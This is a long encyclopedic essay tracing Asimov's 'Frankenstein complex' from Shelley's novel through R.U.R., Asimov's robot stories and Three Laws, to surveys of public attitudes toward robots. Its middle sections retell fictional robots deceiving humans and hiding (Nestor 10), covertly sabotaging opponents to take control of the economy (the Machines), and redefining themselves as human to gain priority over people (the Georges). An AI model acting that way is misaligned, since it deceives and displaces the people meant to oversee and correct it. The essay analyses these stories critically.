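# The Frankenstein complex: Isaac Asimov's name for the fear of created minds

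## Mary Shelley's novel and the plot Asimov inherited, 1818 to 1939

The Frankenstein complex is science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's name for an unreasoning fear that robots, or other minds people create, will turn on their makers. It still comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some who doubt that AI could escape human control dismiss the warnings as this old fear, and others reply that a fear's age has no bearing on whether it is right. Asimov introduced the term in a 1947 story, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Frankenstein Monster*, but the plot he had in mind goes back to 1818.

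### The novel

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, Frankenstein is the maker of a creature who is never named. Shelley began the book near Geneva in the cold, rainy summer of 1816, after she and her friends agreed to each write a ghost story.

Victor Frankenstein, a Genevan student at the university of Ingolstadt, works out how to give life to dead matter. He collects his materials from charnel houses, the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, and he makes the body about eight feet tall because small parts would slow him down. He expects a new species to bless him as its creator. The creature opens its eyes on a November night, after nearly two years of work. The sight disgusts Victor and he runs to his bedroom. The creature follows, lifts the bed curtain, tries to speak and stretches out a hand. Victor runs out of the house and makes no arrangements for the creature.

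About two years later the creature meets him on a glacier below Mont Blanc and tells him what happened next. It had woken knowing nothing. It learned about fire by putting its hand into one. Villagers drove it off with stones, and it hid in a hovel built against a cottage, where it watched a poor family through a chink in the wall and learned to speak, and later to read, by listening to them. When it saw that the family was going hungry, it stopped stealing their food, and at night it cut their firewood. It planned its introduction carefully, choosing to call on the blind old father while the others were out. The old man received it kindly, but his son came home and beat it with a stick. Later it pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and the man who was with her shot it.

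Near Geneva the creature seized a small boy, hoping that a child so young would not yet have learned to hate ugliness and might grow up as its friend. The boy screamed and threatened that his father, M. Frankenstein, would punish it. The creature strangled him, took the portrait he was wearing and hid it in the dress of a young woman, Justine, who was executed for the murder.

On the glacier, the creature asks Victor for a companion as ugly as itself and promises that they will leave for the wilds of South America. Victor agrees. He sets up a laboratory in the Orkneys and half finishes the female, but then changes his mind and tears her to pieces while the creature watches through the window. "You are my creator, but I am your master," it tells him that night. It kills his closest friend, and then his bride on their wedding night. Victor chases it into the Arctic and dies on the ship of Robert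 Walton, an English explorer whose letters to his sister frame the story. The creature mourns over Victor's body and leaves on a raft of ice, saying that it will burn itself on a funeral pyre.

### Forbidden knowledge, or a maker who ran away

Victor tells all this to Walton as a warning. He refuses to pass on the secret of life and asks Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". Many readers have accepted the warning and concluded that there are things people are not meant to know, and that Victor's ruin is the penalty for discovering one. The subtitle fits this reading, since Prometheus stole fire from Zeus to give to mankind and suffered for it. An essay on technophobia from Aberystwyth University gives the harshest version of the moral, that only God can make a living soul and those who try to rival him deserve to die. Shelley gave this moral some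 support in her introduction to the 1831 edition, where she called any human attempt to mock the Creator's mechanism "supremely frightful".

Victor is inconsistent about the dangers of ambition. When Walton's crew, trapped in the ice, ask to go home, the dying Victor tells them that only cowards would turn back. His last words advise Walton to avoid ambition, even the apparently innocent ambition of science, but then he half withdraws the advice by adding that although he has failed, "yet another may succeed". He also traces his ruin to a boyhood love of the alchemist Cornelius Agrippa. His father called Agrippa's book trash without explaining that modern science had overtaken it. Victor thinks a short explanation might have saved him, a theory that has little to do with forbidden knowledge. The preface to the first edition warns readers against inferring any philosophical doctrine from the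 hero's opinions.

The other reading starts from the creature's side of the argument. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor on the glacier, and it asks him to do his duty as its maker. Victor admits that he then felt for the first time that a creator has duties to what he creates. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known version of this reading in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner locates the fault in Victor's flight on the night the creature comes to life and his two years of silence afterward. He takes the novel's subject to be the plight of things "created but not in a context of sufficient care", and finds its clearest statement in the lines from *Paradise Lost* on Shelley's title page, where Adam complains to God that he never asked to be made. In Winner's account, Victor believes first that his invention will be perfect and then that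 it is a disaster about which nothing can be done, and both beliefs excuse him from looking after it.

Winner's book is about people's loss of control over technology in general, and he expected critics to dismiss it as "Frankensteinian". He replied by asking whether they meant Shelley's novel or the movie. If they meant the novel, he gladly accepted the comparison, because he thought societies release powerful inventions, stop paying attention to them, and are then surprised by the consequences.

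The abandonment reading probably has more support in the text, but Winner makes the creature seem more innocent than it is. He says that it caused the boy's death unintentionally, but in the novel it learns the boy's surname, announces that he will be its first victim, and exults over the body. Nor is it obvious that a more dutiful Victor could have prevented the rest, since the villagers, the cottagers and the man at the river all turn on the creature at first sight. The creature itself tells Victor that human senses are a barrier it can never get past. Much of the evidence for its early goodness is also its own testimony, and Victor warned Walton that it was persuasive.

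Neither reading quite covers the scene in the Orkneys, which matters a good deal for Asimov's word "unreasoning". On the night of the creation, Victor panics at the creature's face. Three years later, with the female half finished, he works through the risks. He does not know what character she will have, and she might be far worse than the first. The creature has sworn to leave human society but she has not, and as a thinking being she may well refuse to honour a bargain made before she existed. The two might hate each other. If they do not, they might have children, and their descendants could threaten the survival of the human race. The argument has weaknesses (he never considers making her unable to bear children), and Victor is frightened, has already failed in one duty and is about to break a promise. Still, he is reasoning about what a new kind of mind might do, and a reader can only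 answer him by examining the steps of his argument.

### What the films kept

The familiar Hollywood version keeps very little of Shelley's novel. As Winner summarises it, a brilliant and deranged scientist assembles a body from stolen parts, and his demented assistant, Igor, brings him a criminal's brain by mistake. The monster wakes, wrecks the laboratory, smashes its maker and roams the countryside killing people until the townsfolk hunt it down. The details changed over some forty years of films, whose actors included Boris Karloff, Bela Lugosi and Peter Cushing. The novel has no assistant, no criminal brain, no random rampage and no mob that restores order at the end. Nor does the scientist throw a switch, which Aberystwyth University counts as a key feature of the film versions.

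The criminal brain is the most damaging of these changes. Shelley's creature turns violent after repeated beatings and refusals. A creature with a criminal's brain is dangerous before anyone has spoken to it, so how its maker behaves after that night hardly matters, and the only sensible response is to kill it. The maker's fault then lies in creating it at all, which favours the forbidden-knowledge reading, with the mad scientist as the punished sinner. The fit is slightly awkward, because the mix-up over brains is an accident that a more careful assistant would have prevented.

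Asimov held that Shelley's novel and its stage and film versions together had an enormous influence on the popular imagination. But people remembered the story as the films told it, and mostly learned to expect the films' creature, which had a bad brain. SF Encyclopedia notes that common usage has even moved the name "Frankenstein" from the man to the monster.

### From flesh to machines

Shelley's creature is made of flesh, but machines took over its role in stages and brought two rather different fears with them. In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), philosophers persuade a whole country to destroy its machines, arguing that machines are improving so fast that they will become conscious and leave humans as the inferior race. The fear here is of being supplanted, not attacked. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1893), an artificial chess player strangles its maker, which is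 much closer to the Frankenstein of the films. A second essay from Aberystwyth University lists both works among the forerunners of the robot story.

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, by the Czech playwright Karel Capek (1923), combines the two fears in one plot. Capek wrote the play in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York the next year; the English text dates from 1923. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.

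Capek's robots are biological, not metal. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovers a substance that behaves like living matter but has a different chemistry, and spends ten years making an artificial man who lives for three days. His motive fits the forbidden-knowledge reading. Domin, the factory's manager, says more bluntly than Victor ever does that Rossum wanted to be a "scientific substitute for God" and to prove that God was no longer necessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, has no interest in God. He wants cheap workers, so he goes through human anatomy and leaves out whatever does not help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. By the time the play opens, the factory is shipping robots by the thousand.

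Ten years later women have stopped having children. Dr. Gall, a scientist at the factory, explains that robots have made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers want more too. Gall says nobody dares to demand a complete stop, because people would stone anyone who did. He has secretly made a few hundred robots more human because Domin's wife, Helena, wanted it, and these robots lead a revolt. One of them, Radius, tells her that he wants no master and would like to be master over people. The managers on their island wait anxiously for the mail boat, and when it docks on time they drink to the timetable, sure that order has returned. But the boat carries only leaflets in which the robots order one another to kill every man and woman, save the factories and go back to work.

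The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. This choice serves them badly, because robots wear out in about twenty years and Helena has burned the formula for making more. In *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract published by Literary Hub, the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes sees a parallel between their predicament and the creature begging Victor for a mate. The play also carries out what Victor feared in the Orkneys, that a manufactured race would multiply until it threatened the human one. In Capek's version, the robots multiply because a company sells them.

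A great many people want something from the robots and nobody is in a position to stop, so it is hard to blame this catastrophe on one man's curiosity or his desertion of his creature. Capek thought his critics had missed the point by focusing so closely on the machines. He replied in *The Saturday Review* that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", a passage quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

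His imitators mostly kept the revolt. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), a deranged inventor builds a robot double of a good woman to ruin the city's workers. The workers burn the robot at the stake, and the inventor falls to his death from the cathedral roof. Harl Vincent's robot "Rex" (1934) takes over the world and is about to remake humanity in its own image when its regime falls. Asimov later complained that science fiction in those years had just one robot plot, in which robots were created and destroyed their creator. SF Encyclopedia calls the complaint "a trifle disingenuous", because several writers had published stories about sympathetic robots before Asimov did.

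One of these was "I, Robot", published in *Amazing Stories* in January 1939 by the brothers Earl and Otto Binder under the pen name Eando Binder. (Asimov's publisher later put the same title on a collection of his stories, over his objections.) The robot, Adam Link, writes the story as a confession. Dr. Charles Link has built him in a basement. Unlike Victor, he stays with his creation, teaches him to walk, talk and behave, and gives him a name. Adam wants only to serve. Then a heavy object falls on Dr. Link and kills him. The housekeeper, terrified of the robot from the start, assumes murder and calls in armed men. They will not listen to Adam, and while hunting him they accidentally kill Dr. Link's dog, the one creature that had accepted him without question. He begins to fight back. At the house he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*, which Dr. Link had hidden from him, and begins to see why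 everyone took him for a killer. He decides that a hearing is not worth several human lives, finishes his confession and prepares to switch himself off.

Binder changed the source of the danger to people who already know how stories about artificial men end. Adam has a responsible maker and a good character, so neither forbidden knowledge nor abandonment can account for what happens to him. The roboticist Robin Murphy, in Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), treats this explicit link between Adam's mistreatment and Shelley's creature as the source of Asimov's term. Binder did arrange the story in Adam's favor, since readers know from Adam's own account that he is innocent, and the armed men had no such account.

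The story caught Asimov's attention, as he recalled in a passage that Literary Hub reprints. Two months after reading it, he began "Robbie", about a sympathetic robot of his own.

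## How Asimov named the fear and tried to answer it, 1940 to 1992

"Robbie" first appeared in September 1940. Robbie is a mute robot nursemaid, and the mother of the girl he looks after wants to get rid of him. In the revised version collected in *I, Robot* (1950), Mrs. Weston worries that the machine has no soul, that nobody knows what it may be thinking, and that "some little jigger will come loose" and send it berserk. The neighbours keep their children away, and New York has just banned robots from its streets between sunset and sunrise. Her husband answers that Robbie is safer than any human nursemaid because his makers built him to be faithful and he cannot be anything else. Yet he shivers as he says that nothing could go wrong. To keep the peace, he sends Robbie back to the factory. Their daughter pines for Robbie, finds him on a factory tour and runs toward him across the path of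 a tractor. Robbie snatches her out of the way, and Mrs. Weston lets him stay.

Asimov had set out to write something close to Binder's Adam Link. As he recalled in *The Complete Robot* (1982), most of the robot stories he read as a teenager were of a kind he called Robot-as-Menace. In a much smaller group, which he called Robot-as-Pathos, cruel people mistreated lovable machines. He meant "Robbie" to belong to the second group, but while writing it he began to think of robots as "industrial products built by matter-of-fact engineers". A company would make them for particular jobs and fit them with safety features, so they did not have to be threats or victims.

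### Hilts and banisters

Asimov disliked the stock plot's moral about forbidden knowledge. He gave his fullest reply in the introduction to his 1964 collection *The Rest of the Robots*. He argued that knowledge has its dangers, but the alternative is to go back to being apes, and people can use knowledge itself as a barrier against those dangers. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. To Asimov, a robot was one more artefact. Building one trespassed on God's territory no more than building a staircase did, and a sensible engineer would think about how it might hurt someone and design accordingly.

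Asimov conceded in *Visiones De Robot*, the Spanish edition of *Robot Visions* (1990), that safety features might be faulty or inadequate, or might fail under unexpected strain. But he said engineers would learn from each failure how to build a better model. He pointed out that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and people still find them very useful.

This seems right as an answer to that moral, but it is weaker as a reason to expect safety. Learning from failures works only if they leave someone able to redesign what failed, and Victor Frankenstein worried in the Orkneys that his own failure might leave no one who could.

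Asimov's equivalent of the hilt was the Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in full in his story "Runaround" in March 1942:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

A robot's behavior depends mostly on how the Laws are ranked. It will walk into a furnace if someone tells it to, because obedience outranks self-preservation, but it will not push a person in, because human safety outranks both. In the stories, the Laws are part of the robot's "positronic" brain, so it cannot choose to ignore them as a person can ignore a statute.

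Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics with John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, in a conversation on 23 December 1940. He shared credit for the wording but claimed the concept, since it was already implicit in George Weston's remark in "Robbie" that the robot could not help being faithful. He insisted that the First Law also forbid robots to let people come to harm through inaction because of Arthur Hugh Clough's satirical poem "The Latest Decalogue", which adds to the commandment against killing that one need not try too hard to keep other people alive. Asimov did not want robots to have that loophole, and in March 1947 he published a story about what would happen if they did.

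### "Little Lost Robot"

The story is set at Hyper Base, a research station in the asteroids where physicists are developing a drive for interstellar travel. They sometimes have to work for short periods in gamma radiation that would take much longer to hurt them. Ordinary robots rush in to drag them out, and if the field is strong enough, it destroys the robots' brains on the way. The staff tried reasoning with the robots, who replied that a man who could safely stay for half an hour might forget and stay for an hour. Strict orders also failed, because the First Law outranks orders.

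The government had the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, build a dozen robots with a shortened First Law. These robots, of a model nicknamed Nestor, may not harm a human being, but they don't have to prevent harm. The project is secret because officials have always told opponents of robots that every robot has an unbreakable First Law.

An overworked physicist, Gerald Black, loses his temper with a modified robot called Nestor 10 and, in a string of obscenities, tells it to go lose itself. The robot obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary Nestors that look identical to it on a visiting cargo ship, and all 63 deny ever having worked at the base. U.S. Robots sends Susan Calvin, its robopsychologist (an expert on how robots think), and Peter Bogert, its chief mathematician. After hearing the facts, Calvin advises destroying all 63, but Bogert points out that they cost thirty thousand dollars each.

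Calvin and Bogert argue the next morning. Calvin says that all normal life resents being dominated, especially by something inferior to itself. Robots are stronger than people and in some respects cleverer, and only the First Law keeps them obedient. Without it, she says, a robot would kill the first person who gave it an order. Bogert, amused, tells her, "This Frankenstein Complex you're exhibiting has a certain justification," and adds that this is why the First Law exists. But nobody has removed the Law, he says, only modified it. He admits that the change makes the robots' brains less stable, but says they are still within safe limits and that the modified robots have worked at the base for nine months without trouble.

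This is an odd place for the term to start. The first person in Asimov's fiction to receive the diagnosis is Calvin, the company's leading expert on robots, who calls them "a cleaner, better breed than we are" in the interview that frames *I, Robot*. Bogert, who makes the diagnosis, works for the same company, which built the dangerous robots and rents them out. He also tells the general in charge of the base that Calvin is neurotic and has paranoid tendencies, and he refuses to show her his calculations of how unstable the modified robots are. He concedes that her fear has a basis but treats it as a symptom.

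Later Bogert challenges her to name one way a modified robot could hurt anyone. She asks him to suppose that a robot drops a heavy weight above a man, knowing it is strong and quick enough to catch the weight before it lands. The Law allows this because letting go does the man no harm. Once the weight is falling, the danger comes from gravity and not from anything the robot is doing, and the robot changes its mind about catching it. An ordinary robot would have to catch it anyway, because it may not let a human come to harm. The shortened Law has no such clause, so the modified robot can let the weight kill the man without breaking its Law.

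Bogert calls this "an awful stretch of imagination", but the argument is sound, provided the robot has some reason to change its mind. If it meant from the start to let the weight fall, dropping it would break even the shortened Law. Calvin's theory of resentment gives it that reason, but the theory is much more speculative than the loophole.

She then tries to identify Nestor 10. A weight drops toward a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The ordinary robots have to spring forward to save him and Nestor 10 does not, but over ten drops all 63 spring forward because Nestor 10 is imitating the others. Next she tells the robots that lethal electric cables lie between them and the man. The ordinary robots should still try to reach him, and only Nestor 10 should be free to stay put, but none of them moves. During the night, one robot had argued that a robot that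 died on the way would save nobody and could not help the next person in danger, but none of them can remember which robot said it.

Calvin again demands that the general separate the robots or destroy them, and he threatens her with prison if she goes public. She finally identifies Nestor 10 with a trick. The robots hear that gamma rays will lie between them and the person in danger, this time Calvin herself, but the rays are really harmless infrared. The ordinary robots cannot tell the difference and stay seated. Nestor 10, which has learned some physics at the base, sees that the rays are harmless and starts forward, forgetting for a moment that the others know less. When Calvin calls it over, it comes a few steps at a time, talking about its orders to stay lost, its own intelligence and the weakness of human masters. Then it puts an arm on her shoulder and forces her to the ground. Black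 floods the room with real gamma rays and kills it.

Calvin was right on the main point. After nine quiet months, a modified robot had lied, manipulated the other robots and finally laid hands on a human being. But the ending also partly supports Bogert. Calvin says afterwards that she does not think it was exactly an attack, because Nestor 10 was only trying to attack her and what was left of the First Law was holding it back. That is close to Bogert's claim that a modified Law is still a law. No robot uses the falling-weight trick. The 62 ordinary robots, which Calvin had wanted to scrap, leave on their ship and presumably go to work. The base agrees to destroy the other modified Nestors, although Bogert had found them friendly.

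The robots' opponents on Earth, whom the general calls "Fundamentalist radicals", have the strongest grievance, because their government lied when it told them that every robot had an unbreakable First Law.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts "Little Lost Robot" as Asimov's first sinister-robot story and connects it with the suspicion of technology that followed the atom bomb. Decades later, when a reader accused him of losing his nerve because a new story showed the dangerous side of robots, Asimov cited "Little Lost Robot" as proof that this side had always concerned him. In a 1979 essay on whether robots are an enemy, he stressed that the Laws are not natural to robots. People have to build them in and may prefer not to, for instance in a guard robot that throws out intruders or a weapon that fires without a human operator. He expected accidents with such machines to convince people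 that they needed the Laws, as happens at Hyper Base in "Little Lost Robot" after a robot nearly kills Susan Calvin.

### From Calvin's fear to everyone's

Wiktionary's *Frankenstein complex* locates the term on page 116 of the March 1947 *Astounding*, in Bogert's reply to Calvin. Some accounts, including You On AI's *The Frankenstein Complex*, date it to 1964. This is an easy mistake, because the introduction with the hilts and banisters appeared that year and discusses the complex by name.

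The term's meaning had changed in the meantime. Bogert applied it to one well-informed woman with a specific worry. In later stories and essays it mostly describes the public, whose hostility Asimov had been writing about since "Robbie". In his novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a roboticist explains that the phrase comes from an old novel about a robot that turned on its creator, and adds that he has never read it. By 1985, in an anthology edited with Patricia Warrick and Martin Greenberg, Asimov was defining the complex as "the unreasoning human fear of robots". This definition omits the "certain justification" that Bogert had granted the fear. Under it, a person who fears robots for good reasons does not have a Frankenstein complex, so anyone making the diagnosis has to examine the person's reasons first. Bogert could examine the woman's reasons because they were in his calculations, which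 he would not show.

The word "fear" also covered both superstition about robots and concern about being replaced by them. In the opening pages of *I, Robot*, Calvin remembers that labour unions opposed robots because they competed for human jobs, while some religious groups had "superstitious objections", and she dismisses all of it as ridiculous. But the unions' objection was not superstitious, since robots do a great deal of their members' work in the stories. Asimov later took this concern more seriously. In 1981 he wrote that the great fear was "not that machinery will harm us" but that it would supplant us and make us obsolete. He said that every story about intelligent machines has the same basic plot, in which people make the machine to serve them and it ends up dominating them.

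The Three Laws do not answer the fear of being replaced. A robot that never hurts anyone and always obeys is, if anything, a more attractive replacement for a human worker than one that might go berserk. Asimov tried several other answers in short magazine essays of the late 1970s. He argued that robots might create more jobs than they destroyed, although he admitted that the transition would be hard and that some people would be too old or too poorly trained to make it. He also argued that human and computer intelligence were so different in origin and material that they would complement each other instead of competing. Computers would do the arithmetic, and people would supply intuition and the ability to see a problem whole, which he thought nobody would ever be able to program. Later computers have made that forecast hard to defend. He had also suggested, a little cynically, that given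 humanity's record, its replacement might have a good side.

### What his own stories do to the diagnosis

Asimov did not mind breaking his own pattern. He admitted that "Sally", his story about self-driving cars with minds of their own, has "more than a hint of Robot-as-Menace", and asked who was there to stop him. The story does little to challenge his diagnosis, because its cars show no sign of having the Three Laws. His stories in which the Laws are fully in force are harder to reconcile with it.

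In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, vast computers called the Machines run the world economy. They have abolished war and hunger, and they obey the First Law. Then small errors appear, such as overproduced steel and a canal behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines, is sabotaging them, and he wants to outlaw it. Calvin tells him not to bother, because the Machines are arranging the errors themselves so that the Society's members lose their positions of influence. They apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, which would suffer if they were destroyed, so they protect themselves and disarm their opponents. They do not explain this because doing so would hurt people's pride. Byerley protests that the Society must then be right, and that mankind "has lost its own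 say in its future". Calvin replies that mankind never had any, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand, and she thinks the outcome may be wonderful.

Nobody in this story comes to serious harm, so it succeeds as a reply to the fear of attack, but it shows the fear of being supplanted to be almost entirely justified. The anti-Machine movement has described the situation correctly, and the machines are in charge because of the rule that was supposed to keep them subordinate.

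In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), U.S. Robots wants to sell robots on Earth, where public hostility has kept them out. Nobody wants a robot that takes instructions from a small child or a criminal, so the company builds two, George Nine and George Ten, that can judge whose orders to obey. The Georges learn to obey whichever human is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, regardless of outward appearance. They help the company with a plan to win the public over with small, harmless robot animals. Then, alone in storage, they ask each other who is the fittest human they have met, and each names the other. Without breaking any of the Three Laws, they conclude that they count as humans under the Laws and take priority over flesh-and-blood humans, and they settle down to wait for a world in which robots are common.

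The literary scholar Gorman Beauchamp argued in the journal *Mosaic* in 1980 that Asimov's robot stories end up feeding the fear they were supposed to cure. It is hard to disagree after reading these two stories. If robots with perfect safety features can still take over, gently in one story and by redefining who counts as human in the other, then the people who keep robots off the Earth have a better case than the word "unreasoning" suggests.

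After Asimov died in April 1992, Roger Clarke, an information technology consultant, took up a more practical question. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a long thought experiment on whether rules could reliably control semi-autonomous machines. He found problems with almost every word in the rules. A robot told to pull a bar toward itself "firmly" bends it and wrecks an experiment, because a firm pull by a robot is stronger than a person's. A robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone whatever they want to hear. Designers can define "human being" however they choose, and so can robots, as the Georges do. Even an action that helps someone usually carries some risk, so the robot has to judge how much harm to accept. Robbie, for example, knocks the breath out of the girl when he pulls her from the tractor's path. Clarke concluded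 that the stories taken together disprove Asimov's original idea, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain what robots do.

The best reply on Asimov's behalf is that his stories needed the accidents Clarke was counting. Clarke himself quotes Asimov's remark that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts he needed for new stories. The number of failures in the fiction is therefore no guide to how often such rules would fail in a factory. Asimov also claimed only that safety engineering improves with practice, and in many of the stories somebody finds the fault and fixes it. Googe (2017), in a thesis on *I, Robot*, goes further and defends the Laws as a practical ethics concerned with how robots behave.

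But if the failures prove little because Asimov needed them for his plots, so do the successes, since he decided those outcomes too. A story can still show an unforeseen way for a rule to go wrong, and the falling weight would be a real flaw in the rule even if Asimov had made up everything else. His defence from engineering practice also needs a fault that engineers can find. The Machines and the Georges have no such fault because they are working as designed, and by the end of each story the engineers no longer decide what to correct.

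## Whether stories cause the public's fear: roboticists and surveys, 2004 to 2026

Asimov's stories are not evidence of whether real people fear robots, or why. In 2007 Lee McCauley, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, presented the Frankenstein complex to roboticists as a practical problem. He thought public fear would be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots, argued that it was unfounded, and complained that several people had made their names partly by encouraging it. He defined the complex slightly differently from Asimov, as the public's fear of technologies that enter what people commonly regard as God's domain.

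### Five replies to an email

McCauley had read Asimov since high school and knew from the essays that Asimov fully expected real robots to have the Three Laws. He emailed a handful of robotics and AI researchers to ask whether anyone could build the laws into robots. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, from the University of Memphis, reprints five replies. McCauley rightly called the responses unscientific. His question was also slightly loaded, because his email said that the media and Hollywood were fuelling a general fear of intelligent robots.

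Most of the replies explained why the Laws would be hard to build. James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon asked how anyone would encode "come to harm" in a computer. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College said that most robots could not recognise a person as a person, and that predicting the results of each possible action would be harder still. He added that a robot clever enough to do that probably would not run on neat rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, and wiring a law into them would be like using brain surgery to stop people from committing crimes. David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, wrote that a robot arm should look for people before it moves, but that it may fail to see them, and that looking is itself an action with consequences to check. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California observed that robotics textbooks left out the Laws, although the Laws'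 general aims were a priority for any robot that deals with people.

Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham was the only one to discuss whether machines would rebel, an idea McCauley also argued against. Sloman thought intelligent machines could hardly treat people worse than people already treat each other. He expected more intelligent machines to be less likely to act from religious intolerance, nationalism, greed or sadism, because they would have "far better goals to pursue". He called the Three Laws "pretty silly" and a form of speciesism, because he thought a robot with a human's intelligence and friendships should be subject to the same ethics as a human.

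Sloman's argument deals with malice, but the more worrying machines in Asimov, such as the Georges, have none. Sloman also did not explain why greater intelligence should bring better goals. He expected most threats from robots to stay tiny for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was so hard, a reason that has since weakened considerably.

McCauley accepted that the Three Laws were impractical and asked roboticists to preserve the spirit of the Laws by following something like the Hippocratic Oath. This may be good advice, but it is an odd way to reassure a frightened public, because safety would depend on the conscience of whoever builds the robot rather than on a feature of the robot itself.

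### Is the fear Western?

If stories cause the public's fear, people who have read or watched more of them should be more afraid, and the level of fear should differ between countries with different stories. Good arguments should also have little effect on the fear, since arguments did not produce it.

Researchers have mostly compared countries, especially Japan and the West. In 2004 Kaplan offered an explanation for the supposed difference, in what he called a "preliminary exploration" of Japanese culture and of Western myths and novels about artificial beings. He argued that Westerners define themselves partly by contrast with their machines, so a machine in human form looks like a transgression. In his account, the Japanese distinguish less sharply between the natural and the artificial and judge a robot by the same standards as anything else. Researchers who followed him called the Western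 taboo the "Frankenstein syndrome", a phrase from debates over genetic engineering. It is close to Asimov's term but adds a claim about culture.

Japanese science fiction has evil robots too. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924 and, according to *No Place for Robots*, the play set off a Japanese fascination with robots even though its robots wipe out humanity.

The first surveys did not find the Japanese especially fond of robots either. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. The Americans were the most positive. The Japanese were less negative about interacting with robots than the Germans and the Chinese, and about as negative as the British and the Americans. They were also rather concerned about robots and emotions.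 About half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample was not representative of the general public.

For *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to describe in their own words how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread. Just over half of the British said nothing negative, against 29% of the Japanese. The Japanese were more likely to mention social harms such as laziness and unemployment (38% against 13%). Answers to a question about what robots should not do fit Kaplan's theory better. Of the British who answered, 71% named work that needs human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, while most of the Japanese named other things, such as crime and war.

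The same survey asked where people's impressions of humanoid robots came from. Fiction was by far the most common source, named in 87% of the British answers and 80% of the Japanese ones, often as the only source. This is good evidence that people draw on films and comics to picture robots, but many of those people had nothing bad to say about robots. Syrdal and his colleagues did not report whether people who cited fiction were more worried than those who didn't.

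### A questionnaire named after Frankenstein

The researchers turned these answers into the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, 30 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements express everyday worries, some express hopes, and a few express the idea that some knowledge is forbidden, such as "The development of humanoid robots is blasphemous."

*The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire*, by Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn, followed a first trial in Japan and compared 146 Westerners with a matched group drawn from 1,000 Japanese. The Japanese were again more negative, though their average for general negative attitudes was only slightly higher (4.31 against 4.23). They also agreed more with objections of principle, including blasphemy, but both groups mostly rejected these, with averages of 3.06 for the Japanese and 2.55 for the Westerners.

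Syrdal and his colleagues thought the averages mattered less than how the answers correlated. Westerners who agreed with the positive statements tended to disagree with the negative ones (a correlation of −0.39), but among the Japanese the two were practically uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers took this as support for Kaplan, since Westerners seemed to react to humanoid robots as such, while the Japanese seemed to judge each issue separately.

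This argument is clever, but the survey data probably can't support it. Tightly linked answers show that people have a consistent view of robots, but not that the view is a taboo or that it came from novels. Someone who had read a lot about robotics and decided firmly in favour would also answer consistently, and the Westerners in this sample did lean in favour. They had volunteered through social media adverts and a university intranet, while a survey company had recruited the Japanese participants.

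Sampling may matter more than culture, because a better-controlled survey reversed the result. For *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn used one company to recruit 100 people in each country in early 2014, half in their twenties and half in their fifties. This time the British had clearly more negative feelings, and nationality accounted for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

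However, the British were no more likely than the Japanese to call humanoid robots blasphemous or to say that the science behind them was off limits. The combined score for the three statements of this kind could range from 3 to 21, and the average was 9.9, slightly towards disagreement. Answers did not vary with religious commitment either, although the survey measured that with a single crude question. These results count against McCauley's version of the complex. People who agreed with the blasphemy statements did tend to have more negative feelings in general, so he may have been right about some individuals. But the extra unease in Britain cannot have come from a stronger sense that roboticists were trespassing on God's domain.

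The nine statements behind the British score cover lost jobs, laziness, compensation for accidents, less contact between people, over-dependence, a bad influence on children, and robots that make judgements, have emotions or develop into human beings. The statement about jobs had the strongest link to the rest. The only direct statement about losing control, that humanoid robots will come to dominate society, was left out of the scoring because answers to it did not fit cleanly with any one group of statements. A high score on a questionnaire named after Frankenstein therefore mostly reflects the fear of being supplanted and some ordinary worries about daily life. None of the 30 statements mentions fraud or privacy. A person can worry about both while believing that machines will always do exactly what their owners tell them. In a survey with only a general question about concern over AI,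 that person would give the same answer as someone who expects an uprising.

### Other differences between countries

Even if a survey reliably found that one country feared robots more than another, stories would be only one possible cause. Lee and Šabanović surveyed 73 South Koreans, 99 Americans and 46 Turks for *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (2014), and the results at first seemed to support the view that stories cause the fear. The Americans thought the media portrayed robots as scarier and meaner than the other two groups did. They were also the least willing to have a robot at home, at 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the Koreans and 3.8 for the Turks.

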